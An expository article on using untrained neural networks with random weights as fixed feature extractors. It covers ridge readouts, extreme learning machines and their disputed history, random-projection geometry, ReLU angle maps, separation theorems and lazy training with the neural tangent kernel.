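# Untrained random neural networks as feature extractors: when fixed random weights can stand in for trained ones

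## What an untrained feature extractor is, and what it can replace

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products (often with an extra constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without an activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

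Training starts from random weights, usually small numbers from a bell curve or a uniform distribution around zero. The weights are random because units with identical weights would receive identical corrections and stay copies of each other. Training then adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. An untrained network skips this stage and keeps its random starting weights. The activations of its hidden units (the units between input and output) are random features. With a simple trained layer on top, an untrained network sometimes does as well as one in which training has set every weight.

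For a network with one hidden layer, Scardapane and Wang (2018), in *Randomness in Neural Networks*, write the output as

f(x) = β₁h₁(x) + β₂h₂(x) + … + βₘhₘ(x)

where x is the input, h₁ to hₘ are the random features, m is the width of the hidden layer, and the β's are the weights of the final layer, the readout. Only the β's come from data. To find them, one computes the features of all N training examples, stacks them in a matrix H with a row for each example and a column for each unit, and collects the N desired outputs in a vector y. Least squares means choosing the β that makes the squared error ‖Hβ − y‖² smallest. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖β‖² on large coefficients, which steadies the fit when the features are many or nearly redundant. Its solution is

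β = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

with I the identity matrix. A single step of linear algebra therefore gives the optimal readout for those features and that penalty, whereas training all the weights is a long search that can end in different places.

The same solution can be written as β = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, which explains why kernels come up so often in this subject. The entry of HHᵀ in row i and column j is the inner product of the features of examples i and j, which is the sum of their unit-by-unit products. A kernel is a function that gives such a similarity for any two inputs. The prediction for a new input depends on the features only through the kernel, so two networks with different hidden units but the same kernel make the same ridge predictions. Random Fourier features start from a kernel and use random units to approximate it. Reservoir computing fits the same sort of readout to a recurrent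 network, whose units feed back into each other.

Researchers keep the readout linear partly for convenience and partly because a powerful readout could solve the task without relying on the features. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) traces the habit to neuroscience, where a linear readout is a rough model of what the next brain region could easily extract. The model is rough because many dendrites, the input branches of neurons, compute nonlinearly, so a linear test can underestimate how usable a feature is.

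### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Random weights work as well as trained ones" can mean any of the following.

- Claim A: the raw output of an untrained network, with nothing fitted anywhere, matches the output of a trained network.
- Claim B: a readout fitted to random features matches a fully trained network.
- Claim C: a network matches a fully trained one when most of its weights stay random, but training changes other parts of it or selects which random weights to keep.

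Claim A is false when the task is to label inputs correctly, because an untrained network's expected accuracy with C classes is exactly 1/C (ties aside). That is 10 percent with ten classes and 0.1 percent with the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. To see why, suppose the network has one output unit per class and answers with the class of its most active unit. If we keep the weights fixed and rotate the class names around the output units, one position at a time, the same unit stays the most active for any given input, so the answer is right in exactly one of the C rotations. The accuracies of the C rotations therefore add up to 1, and their average is 1/C. Random initialisation uses the same distribution for every output unit, so all C rotations are equally likely and the expected accuracy equals this average. This holds for any depth, width or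 architecture, even when the classes are imbalanced.

That is an average over draws. On a task with two classes, a particular draw may well score 70 percent, but the same network with its two outputs swapped was equally likely to be drawn and scores 30 percent. Drawing a hundred networks and keeping the best one uses the labels to select a network, so it belongs under claim C. The proof also doesn't cover properties that don't depend on which output unit is which, such as the distance between the outputs for two different inputs.

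Fitting a readout removes the obstacle, because the fit decides how much weight each feature gets. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) reports results on ImageNet. A linear classifier on the raw images, about 150,000 numbers each, got 3.4 percent of the test images right. A linear classifier on 4,096 features from untrained copies of ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, got 10.3 percent, about three times the raw-pixel accuracy and a hundred times chance. With 31,568 such features, accuracy rose to 12.2 percent, and to 15.2 percent when a two-layer network replaced the linear classifier. A fully trained ResNet-18 reaches about 70 percent, so claim B fails by a wide margin on this task.

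Claim C covers a much larger family. In *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing*, Wimmer, Mehnert and Condurache (2023) describe this family as networks in which training changes d of the D weights and the other D − d stay frozen at their random starting values. The freezing rate is 1 − d/D. Pruning, which removes connections, is the special case of freezing weights at zero. Under this description, claim B is also a special case, in which whole layers stay frozen and only the readout is trained.

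The two are still worth distinguishing because the position of the trained weights matters. If all the trained weights come after the random ones, the features depend only on the input and the random draw, and can be computed before seeing any labels. If some come before or among the random weights, training changes what the random weights receive, and therefore changes the features. A high freezing rate can also mislead, since a network of ten million weights with 99 percent frozen still has 100,000 trained ones.

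### A fitted readout by hand

The exclusive-or function, XOR, is a small example of claim B. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No linear readout on the inputs themselves can compute it. For any linear function f, with or without a constant, f(1,0) + f(0,1) equals f(0,0) + f(1,1), but for XOR the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.

Now put three fixed hidden units in between:

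h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 2h₃ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is correct for any readout. The other three rows give three equations in three unknowns, β₁ + 0.5β₃ = 1, β₂ + 0.5β₃ = 1 and 0.5β₁ + 0.5β₂ + β₃ = 0, and their only solution is 2, 2, −2. Least squares finds it with zero error. The fit set only these three numbers. The six weights inside the hidden units did not change, and the h columns were computed without using XOR.

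This example uses six weights chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Three units with randomly drawn weights are often too few. A unit with two negative weights outputs zero on all four inputs, and a unit with two positive weights never reaches the flat part of ReLU, so it behaves like a linear unit. If the weights are independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero and the units have no biases, three units allow an exact fit in only about 36 percent of draws. Ten units allow one in more than 99 percent, so there is no need to search for the right units when there are enough random ones.

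Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006), in *Extreme learning machine*, gave a general version of this. For N distinct training examples and N hidden units with random weights and biases, they argued, the matrix H is invertible with probability one, so some readout fits all N examples exactly. They stated the theorem for every infinitely differentiable activation function, which is too generous. That class contains g(x) = x, and a hidden layer of such units only recombines the inputs; polynomials in general have to be left out. For sigmoids, the S-shaped functions that the three authors used in their experiments, the result is sound. (ReLU has a kink at zero and lies outside the theorem.)

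With as many units as examples, the network can fit any targets exactly, even labels assigned by coin toss. The theorem therefore shows that a wide random layer can memorise its training data, but not how well the network will do on new inputs. On generalisation, Huang and colleagues relied on experiments and on a separate argument that, among readouts with equal training error, the one with the smallest coefficients tends to generalise best.

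Widening the random layer does not help indefinitely on real data. In *Exploring classification, clustering, and its limits in a compressed hidden space*, Xie and Roshan turned each of 52 datasets from a public archive into a two-class problem and fitted a linear support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes) to a layer of random on-off units. Average test error fell as they added units, then leveled off after about 10,000. With a compressed version of the features, it was 11.4 percent at 100,000 units and 11.8 percent at a million. That rise is small, and each dataset had only one split into training and test data, so the plateau is better supported than the rise. The hidden layer was not entirely random, because they placed each unit's threshold between projections of the training inputs. The thresholds therefore depended on those inputs, but not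 on the labels.

### What counts as a match

All three claims use the word "match", which researchers measure in different ways. The usual measure is task accuracy, the share of right answers. A stricter one is the difference between the two networks' outputs on the same inputs, such as the average squared gap. A third measure is how similarly the two networks represent the inputs. In kernel terms, the representations are similar if the same pairs of inputs are alike in both.

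These measures can disagree. Two classifiers with 90 percent accuracy give different answers on a fifth of the test set if they make their mistakes on different inputs. Two networks can also compute the same function with different representations. The sum ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) computes XOR exactly with two hidden units, and both features are zero for (0,0) and (1,1), which have the same answer. In the three-unit network above, (1,1) lies farther from (0,0) than from either input with the opposite answer, and only the readout maps (0,0) and (1,1) to the same value. Conversely, replacing a good network's readout with random numbers leaves its hidden representation unchanged but lowers expected accuracy to 1/C.

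Accuracy is also the measure that most easily leads readers to credit the wrong component. *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* (2026), a study of networks built from hardware such as tunable resistors, reports that the readout function alone exceeded 90 percent on several familiar small datasets, including Iris, Wine and Penguins. Putting the best possible linear network in front of it added only about 2 points. On Yin-Yang, a harder test in which curved boundaries separate the classes, linear networks reached 75 percent, more than twice the rate of guessing, even though they can draw only straight boundaries. A score for random features therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of the same readout on the raw inputs, which was 3.4 percent in the ImageNet experiment.

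### From the perceptron to extreme learning machines

Fixed random features are as old as the perceptron. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a machine with a retina of sensory units, association units wired to random points on the retina, and response units that gave the answer. Learning changed how strongly the association units acted on the response units but did not change their random inputs. Rosenblatt (1961) then defined the elementary perceptron as having fixed connections into the association units and variable ones out of them. He proved that for every way of sorting on-off patterns into two classes, some elementary perceptron classifies every pattern correctly. The proof uses one purpose-built association unit for every possible pattern, or 2⁴⁰⁰ units for a 20 by 20 retina, and Rosenblatt granted that it was of little practical interest. He also named the lack of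 generalisation to new stimuli as a main deficiency of these machines. Interest in random features returned around 1990. According to Suganthan and Katuwal (2021), in *On the origins of randomization-based feedforward neural networks*, random centres for radial basis function networks, whose units respond to inputs near a chosen point, date from 1988, and Schmidt and colleagues published a network with random sigmoid units in 1992. In 1994, Y.-H. Pao's group published the random vector functional-link network, in which the readout receives both the raw inputs and the random features.

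In 2006 Huang and colleagues presented much the same procedure under the name "extreme learning machine". They assigned the hidden weights and biases at random, computed H, and solved for the readout with a pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse that gives the smallest least-squares solution. They reported training thousands of times faster than conventional methods. Wang and Wan objected in *Comments on “The Extreme Learning Machine”* (2008) that the method needed no new name, since it differed from Pao's network only in leaving out the direct links from input to output. Guang-Bin Huang replied that the 1988 work had randomised the centres of its units but not their widths, and had dealt with interpolation, not with approximating arbitrary functions. He added in a longer defence, *What are Extreme Learning Machines?* (2015), that the existing proof for Pao's network covered only units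 whose biases depend on the training data. These points about what each group had proved may be fair, but they do not make the procedure new. Suganthan and Katuwal complain that later papers reused the technique under other names without citing the originals. Scardapane and Wang cite a large comparison in which networks with the direct links did significantly better than those without them.

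## Theory: what random weights do to distances and angles

A ridge readout's predictions depend on the features only through their inner products, so a random layer affects the predictions only by changing the lengths of its inputs and the angles between them. In a wide layer, these changes are almost the same from one random draw to the next, and short calculations can predict them.

### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

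Two independent random directions in d dimensions can be represented by unit vectors, each equally likely to point anywhere. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate it until the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle is then the first coordinate of the second vector. Its mean is 0 because each value is as likely as its negative. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 1,024 dimensions this is 1/32, so the angle is typically within about two degrees of 90.

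Large cosines are rarer than the standard deviation alone would suggest. If coin tosses set every entry of both vectors to +1 or −1, the cosine is the average of d independent values of ±1. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sums of independent terms of limited size, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove in *Mathematics of Data Science*, then gives

P(|cos| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²d/2).

The same bound holds for vectors that are equally likely to point anywhere. With d = 1,024 and ε = 0.2, the right side is 2.55 × 10⁻⁹. Twenty thousand vectors form about 200 million pairs, so the chance that any pair reaches 0.2 is at most 200 million times that number, or 0.51. At least 49 percent of draws therefore give 20,000 vectors whose pairwise cosines all stay below 0.2 in size. (The bound is loose, and the true share is about 97 percent.)

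At most 1,024 vectors can be exactly orthogonal in this space, but the number that can be nearly orthogonal grows exponentially with the dimension. The same calculation covers 28,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions and more than 780 million in 2,048. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the limiting distributions of the pairwise angles, including the most extreme ones. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use random directions to show that a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has units if few are active at a time. Because chance alone makes directions nearly orthogonal, finding nearly orthogonal directions inside a language model is not evidence of learning.

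### A random linear layer nearly preserves geometry

Without its activation function, a random layer maps x to Wx/√m, where W has one row for each of the m units and every entry is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each column of W corresponds to one input coordinate and is a random vector in m dimensions. After division by √m, each column has a length close to 1 and any two are nearly orthogonal, so the layer comes close to rotating its inputs into a new space.

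To see how close, consider a single unit. Its value w·x follows a bell curve with variance ‖x‖², so the squared length of the output, divided by that of the input, is an average of m squared standard normal numbers. This average has mean 1. Bandeira and colleagues bound the probability that it misses 1 by ε or more at 2 exp(−mε²/8), for ε below 1. Now apply the bound to the difference x − y for every pair among N inputs. The failure probabilities add up to less than 1 once

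m ≥ 16 ln N / ε²,

and then some W, and for slightly larger m almost every W, preserves all the squared distances to within a factor of 1 ± ε. This is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For 20,000 inputs and a tolerance of 20 percent, it asks for about 4,000 units. The number of input coordinates does not appear, so the same width serves for inputs with a million pixels. Halving the tolerance quadruples the width, whereas squaring the number of inputs only doubles it. A cleverer choice of W would not help much: Garg and colleagues point to a theorem by Noga Alon that gives a nearly matching lower bound.

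If the origin is included as one of the points, the distance bound also covers lengths. Lengths and distances together determine inner products, because 2x·y = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − ‖x − y‖², so the kernel of a wide random linear layer is close to that of the raw inputs. Two photographs that are nearly parallel as vectors stay nearly parallel, although the weights themselves are close to orthogonal.

Such a layer loses little information, but without an activation function, a linear readout of its outputs can only compute linear functions of the original inputs. It therefore can't compute XOR, however many units we add.

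### What ReLU does to an angle

Now put ReLU back. Take two inputs of length 1 with an angle t between them (in radians), and a unit with Gaussian weights w and no bias. Only the part of w in the plane of the two inputs matters, and its direction in that plane is uniformly random. Both inputs activate the unit when that direction is within 90 degrees of each of them, which leaves an arc of π − t out of the full 2π. Averaging the product of the two activations over this arc gives (sin t + (π − t)cos t)/2π. At t = 0 the average is 1/2, the mean squared activation for a single input. Dividing by it yields the cosine of the new angle:

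cos(new) = (sin t + (π − t)cos t)/π.

*Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) traces the formula to Cho and Saul (2009). The formula is exact for an infinitely wide layer and approximate for a finite one. For orthogonal inputs, the right side is 1/π, so their feature vectors are 71.4 degrees apart. Opposite inputs produce feature vectors 90 degrees apart because they activate complementary sets of units. No two feature vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

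When two inputs are about 90 degrees apart, the new cosine is a nearly linear function of the old one, with slope 1/2. This is one reason a ReLU layer can behave like a linear layer with added noise on high-dimensional inputs without much structure, a result called Gaussian equivalence.

Each further random layer applies the same map. The table shows how the angle changes for two pairs of inputs, one starting at 90 degrees and the other at 30.

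| Layers | Pair starting at 90° | Pair starting at 30° | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0° | 30.0° | 3.0 |
| 1 | 71.4° | 28.3° | 2.5 |
| 2 | 60.4° | 26.7° | 2.3 |
| 5 | 42.6° | 23.0° | 1.9 |
| 10 | 29.4° | 18.7° | 1.6 |

All angles shrink toward zero with depth. Each layer reduces a small angle t by about t²/(3π), so after many layers the angle is roughly 3π divided by the number of layers, in radians, whatever it was at the start. Two vectors that start out orthogonal are about 5 degrees apart after 100 layers.

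Angles shrink faster in real networks than the infinite-width formula predicts, because the formula ignores random fluctuations. Jakub and Nica found that in a layer of n units, ln sin²t falls on average by about 2t/(3π) + 2/n, where the second term comes from those fluctuations. This term dominates once the depth is comparable to the width, and from then on the angle shrinks exponentially with depth. They simulated 5,000 networks of width 256, and after 30 layers the spread of angles was statistically indistinguishable from their prediction.

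The feature vectors share a large common part and differ only in a small remainder, so a readout needs large coefficients to use the differences, and ridge regression penalises large coefficients. In their own test, Jakub and Nica trained every layer of 45 architectures, ten times each on three image datasets. Architectures with smaller predicted angles at the start tended to score lower. Each run was a single pass through the data, so the result may reflect slow starts more than final accuracy.

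### Batch normalisation as a remedy

Many networks use batch normalisation between layers. For each unit, it subtracts the mean of the values across a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, analysed only the division, in random networks without nonlinear activations. In a network of width 32, two inputs at a small angle became more orthogonal layer by layer. Without normalisation, orthogonal inputs became aligned in the same network.

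This happens because units differ in how strongly they respond to the part that all the examples share. The division shrinks the large values of units dominated by this common part and enlarges the small values of units in which it happens to be weak. Those small values mostly reflect differences between examples, so each layer shifts weight from what the examples share to what distinguishes them.

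Daneshmand and colleagues proved that the expected departure from orthogonality after ℓ layers is at most 2(1 − 2α/3)^ℓ + 3n/(α√d), for batch size n, width d and a constant α that measures how far the examples are from being linearly dependent. The first term shrinks quickly with depth, but the second is too large for the bound to be of practical use. Given how they scale the features, α can't exceed 1/√n, so with a batch of 100 the bound is uninformative until the width passes nine million. In their simulations, which are better evidence, the departure fell for about 20 layers and then leveled off at a value that shrank roughly as 1/√d.

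*Batch Normalization Decomposed* (2024) finds a different result for random networks that subtract the mean and then apply ReLU. Nearly the whole batch collapses into one cluster, and one or two examples end up at about 90 degrees from it. The proof covers a simplified model, but random networks in general behaved much the same. So how well batch normalisation counters the collapse depends on which of its steps are present and which activation function follows.

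Useful random features lie between complete collapse and complete orthogonality. If all examples have the same features, the readout cannot distinguish them. If all examples are orthogonal to one another, the readout can fit any training labels, but a new input has zero similarity to every training example, so its ridge prediction is zero.

### Do random layers pull classes apart?

Every pair in the table above went through the same map, whatever the labels. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, nevertheless argued that such layers favour classification. According to their formula, the squared distance between two inputs after a random ReLU layer is close to

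½‖x − y‖² + ‖x‖‖y‖ψ, with ψ = (sin t − t cos t)/π.

Since ψ is zero at t = 0 and grows with the angle, distances between points at small angles to each other would shrink the most. Examples of one class usually lie at smaller angles to each other than to examples of other classes, so a random network would pull each class together before any training.

The plus sign should be a minus. The ReLU map can be written as cos(new) = cos t + ψ, and the squared distance is the sum of the squared lengths minus twice the inner product, which gives ½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖‖y‖ψ. Gulcu and Güngör published this correction in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019). For inputs of equal length, the squared distance falls to half its original value at very small angles, about a third at 90 degrees and a quarter at 180. Distances between dissimilar inputs therefore shrink more, which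 is the opposite of the original claim. In their *Correction* (2020), Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein agreed that the formula was wrong but argued that the error affected only one claim. That may be true, but that claim was the basis for saying that random layers inherently tend to keep classes apart.

The theorem on angles by Giryes and colleagues is the ReLU map above, and it still holds. The map preserves the order of angles, so the closest pair stays the closest, but it shrinks the relative differences between them. In the table, if 30 degrees is typical within a class and 90 degrees between classes, ten random layers cut the ratio of the two angles from 3.0 to 1.6. They also acknowledged that random networks are not selective. If an example makes the same angle with a member of its own class and with a member of another, the layer changes both distances by about the same amount.

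### When a random layer makes two classes separable

Random layers also help a linear readout by giving it more coordinates. Each ReLU unit is zero on one side of a hyperplane, the set where w·x + b = 0, and rises on the other. A readout can add up many of these bends into a curved boundary. Without biases, every hyperplane passes through the origin and each feature changes linearly along any ray from it, so a linear readout can't separate three points on one ray with labels A, B, A, however wide the layer is.

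Several theorems give widths at which a random layer makes any two classes at least δ apart separable, meaning that some readout is positive on all of one class and negative on all of the other. The margin is the distance from the dividing hyperplane to the nearest feature vector.

*Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) showed that one layer is enough. The proof orders the N points by distance from the origin. Each point needs a unit that is active on it and inactive on every point of the other class that is no farther out. A random unit meets this condition for a given point with some small probability p, so log(N/η)/p units include one for every point with probability at least 1 − η. The readout coefficients are then chosen one at a time, from the innermost point outward. Each is large enough to give its own point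 the right sign, and it cannot flip the sign of an earlier point, because earlier points of the other class do not activate the unit.

The width this bound requires depends far more on the dimension than on the number of points. Suppose the points lie within distance 1 of the origin, the classes are at least 1 apart, the weight vectors have length 1, and we accept a 1 percent chance of failure. In two dimensions, the bound is about 4,700 units for a hundred points and 9,400 for a million. In ten dimensions, it is 700 billion for a hundred points. These widths are sufficient but not necessary. By Huang and colleagues' result on sigmoid units, a hundred units are enough for a hundred points in any dimension.

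Unlike a count of training points, the separation theorems extend to infinite classes, including inputs that no one has sampled. They also replace the raw dimension with the Gaussian width, which measures how complicated the classes are. The Gaussian width of a set is the average, over random Gaussian directions g, of the largest value of g·x for x in the set. It is about √d for a unit ball in d dimensions and about √10 for a ten-dimensional unit disk, even inside a space of a million dimensions. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) uses it to analyse two random ReLU layers. The second layer may need a number of neurons exponential in the squared Gaussian width, which is manageable when the data lie near a few low-dimensional subspaces. The gap δ between the classes matters more. For a finite set of points, with the bias range held fixed,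 halving δ multiplies the number of neurons required in the first layer by 256.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, reduced the dependence to the square of the Gaussian width for both layers, and showed that some classes require this growth. However, their bound has a prefactor that can be exponential in other quantities, including the number of convex pieces that make up one of the classes. Their result also covers classes that extend to infinity, but such classes need more than a gap between them. For example, suppose three parallel strips run off to the right, with the middle one in class B and the outer two in class A. Two hand-picked units, ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), separate them, but a random network of any fixed depth and width fails with probability one. Far enough to the right, every unit stays either on or off and the network is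 linear, so it maps a point in the middle strip exactly halfway between two points of the outer strips. Liu and Yang rule this out by requiring that the differences between the classes never include both a direction and its opposite.

In practice, layers far narrower than the bounds can work. Liu and Yang arranged four small disks in an XOR pattern in 1,024 dimensions and checked separation for every point of the disks, over 200 random draws per setting. With a squared Gaussian width of 0.05, layers of 8 and 12 units succeeded in 95 percent of draws. With a squared width of 3.0, the layers needed 56 and 256 units. When the dimension of the disks rose from 31 to 511 and the Gaussian width was held nearly constant, the layers still needed 16 and 24 units. These disks were an easy case because they were far apart for their size.

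### Separability and generalisation

For finite sets, Dirksen and colleagues' theorem holds for any labels, so like Huang and colleagues' result, it guarantees memorisation but not accuracy on new inputs. For infinite classes, the theorems guarantee that a readout exists that is right on every possible input, but not that fitting to a limited sample will find it. In standard learning theory, the number of examples that guarantees a low error grows with the square of the ratio between the feature vectors' length and the margin. In the two-dimensional example with a hundred points, the margin that Ghosal and colleagues guarantee is below 10⁻¹⁵², which would require more than 10³⁰⁰ examples. The margin on actual data can be far larger, but the theorem does not show that it is.

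How closely classes are grouped by angle affects how many training examples the readout needs, although classes can be separable without such grouping, as XOR shows. In a wide random layer, the kernel is larger for inputs at smaller angles, so a training example most influences predictions for inputs close to it in direction. If those inputs mostly share its label, a modest sample is enough for good predictions, but if labels alternate between close neighbours, the readout needs examples from almost every neighbourhood.

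The random weights also don't depend on which angles matter for the task. A Gaussian weight vector has no preferred direction, so in a fully connected layer, where every unit receives every input coordinate, rotating or reflecting all the inputs in the same way leaves the distribution of the kernel unchanged. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way is one such transformation, so it doesn't change the expected accuracy of a readout on these features, even though people could no longer recognise the images.

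## Theory: three kinds of linearity, and when training leaves the features fixed

Researchers call random networks linear in three different senses. First, when the hidden weights are frozen, the network's output is a linear function of its readout coefficients, which makes the readout easy to fit. Second, when training changes every weight but only slightly, the output is close to a linear function of those changes, which makes some fully trained networks equivalent to a readout on fixed features. Third, on some high-dimensional data, each random feature is close to a linear function of the input plus noise, which limits what a readout on those features can learn.

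### Linear in the readout

For fixed features, the squared error is a convex function of β, so every local minimum is a global minimum and gradient descent can't get stuck in a worse one. The same is true of the logistic loss and other convex losses.

Random Fourier features use this to speed up kernel methods. Exact kernel ridge regression needs the similarity of every pair of training examples, so a million examples require a table with a trillion entries. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht proposed computing random features whose inner products approximate the kernel and fitting a linear readout to them.

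Take the Gaussian kernel exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between inputs x and y. Draw a vector w of standard normal numbers and compute two features, cos(w·x) and sin(w·x). For the inputs x and y, the sum of the products of these features is

cos(w·x)cos(w·y) + sin(w·x)sin(w·y) = cos(w·(x − y)).

Since w·(x − y) is normally distributed with variance r², its cosine averages exp(−r²/2). Other kernels that depend only on x − y need a different distribution for w. With m independent draws, the average typically differs from the kernel by (1 − exp(−r²))/√(2m), which is never more than 0.71/√m. Ten thousand draws give a typical error of at most about 0.007, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many draws. For a million examples, the feature table then has 20,000 columns, two per draw, and is a fiftieth the size of the kernel table.

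The same 1/√m rate applies to predictions. Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, bounded the test error of readouts on almost any kind of random nonlinear unit. Suppose the target function is an average over all the units that could be drawn, each multiplied by a coefficient no larger than C. If we draw m units and give each one its coefficient divided by m, we reproduce the target with a typical error of C/√m. Training on only N examples adds a similar term, C/√N. The bound is weak when C is large, and C can be very large if the target depends on units that the random draw seldom produces.

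As a layer gets wider, its kernel (divided by the width) approaches its expected value. For ReLU units and inputs of length 1 at an angle t, this value is (sin t + (π − t)cos t)/2π, the average behind the angle map in the previous section. An infinitely wide random layer with a ridge readout is therefore ordinary kernel ridge regression. If the last layer's weights are also random, then in the wide limit the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution over repeated draws of the weights, with the kernel (up to scale) as its covariance.

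*Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* builds its features from raw outputs in this way. Its "neural network prior kernel" is the product of the raw outputs for two inputs, averaged over all draws of the weights. It can be approximated by drawing n separate single-output networks and using their n outputs as features. This is consistent with the failure of claim A. For any one input, the raw output averages zero over the draws, so the average gives no information about the label. Flipping the sign of the last layer leaves the product for two inputs unchanged, so the products don't cancel to zero when averaged. If the last layer's weights are independent with mean zero and variance s², the cross terms between different hidden units cancel, and the average product equals s² times the average inner product of the last hidden layer's features. Many raw outputs together therefore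 contain the same similarities as the hidden features.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, linear classifiers did better with 3,072 of these features than with the 3,072 raw pixel values for every nonlinear architecture tested. A random linear projection only matched the pixels. Extra depth did not improve the features of a fully connected network, as expected if all angles shrink with depth.

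### Linear in the weights

Now let training change every weight. Write w for the list of all the weights and w₀ for their starting values. While the weights stay close to w₀,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) has one entry per weight, the rate at which the output for x changes as that weight changes. These entries depend nonlinearly on x but don't change during training, so the right-hand side is a linear model with fixed features and readout coefficients w − w₀. Training is lazy if the network stays close to this model throughout. The inner product of the gradients for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel.

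Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, work this out for one hidden layer. Let the output be the sum of aⱼσ(wⱼ·x) over m units, divided by √m, where σ is the activation function. The gradient has two blocks:

- for the readout weight aⱼ, the entry is σ(wⱼ·x)/√m, an ordinary random feature
- for the input weights wⱼ, the entries are aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)x/√m.

With ReLU, σ′ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, so the second block contains a copy of the input for each unit, and that unit's random starting weights determine whether the copy is kept or set to zero. A layer of 1,000 units with 100-dimensional inputs has 1,000 random features and 100,000 gradient features. Two inputs at an angle t both activate a unit with probability (π − t)/2π, so for inputs of length 1 and starting weights of variance 1, the tangent kernel of a wide layer is (sin t + 2(π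 − t)cos t)/2π.

A lazily trained network has thus learned a readout on the gradients of the untrained network, even though training adjusted all its weights. Its initial output contributes nothing useful and acts as an offset, so the linear model has to fit y − f(x; w₀) instead of y. In some experiments, *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) removed this offset by initializing the units in pairs with the same input weights and opposite output weights. The initial output is then exactly zero for every input, but the gradients aren't, so the network can still learn.

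Misiakiewicz and Montanari also point out that, with squared error and more weights than examples, gradient descent converges to the exact fit closest to w₀. This is the ridge solution as the penalty λ goes to zero, so the readout formula in the first section can replace the entire training run. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that the linear description becomes exact at infinite width, and found excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linearised versions.

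### What makes training lazy

A model with a single weight can show the effect of the output scale α. Let f(w) = α(w² − 1), where training starts at w = 1 with an output of 0 and the target is 1. The exact solution is w = √(1 + 1/α), and the linearised model's solution is w = 1 + 1/(2α).

| Output scale α | Trained weight | Linearised solution | Change in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4142 | 1.5000 | 41% |
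| 10 | 1.0488 | 1.0500 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.0050 | 1.0050 | 0.5% |

With a large scale, a tiny step of the weight is enough to reach the target, so the gradient hardly changes on the way. Chizat and colleagues turned this into a general criterion for squared error. Training is lazy if

κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖²

is far below 1. The first factor is how far the outputs have to move, Df is the gradient for all inputs together, and D²f measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. In the example, κ is 1/(2α). More generally, multiplying the output by α divides κ by α, provided the output starts at zero. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, and it doesn't mention width at all, so even a small network can be lazy.

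The effect of width depends on the factor in front of the sum over hidden units. Suppose training has to change the output by about 1, and all m units can change it in the same direction. With a factor of 1/√m, a change of δ in every unit adds up to √m·δ, so δ = 1/√m is enough. At 10,000 units, that is a change of about 1 percent in each. With a factor of 1/m, the changes add up to δ, so each unit has to change by about 1 however wide the layer is. In the infinite-width limit, the first factor leads to the tangent kernel and the second to the mean-field limit, in which the features still change during training.

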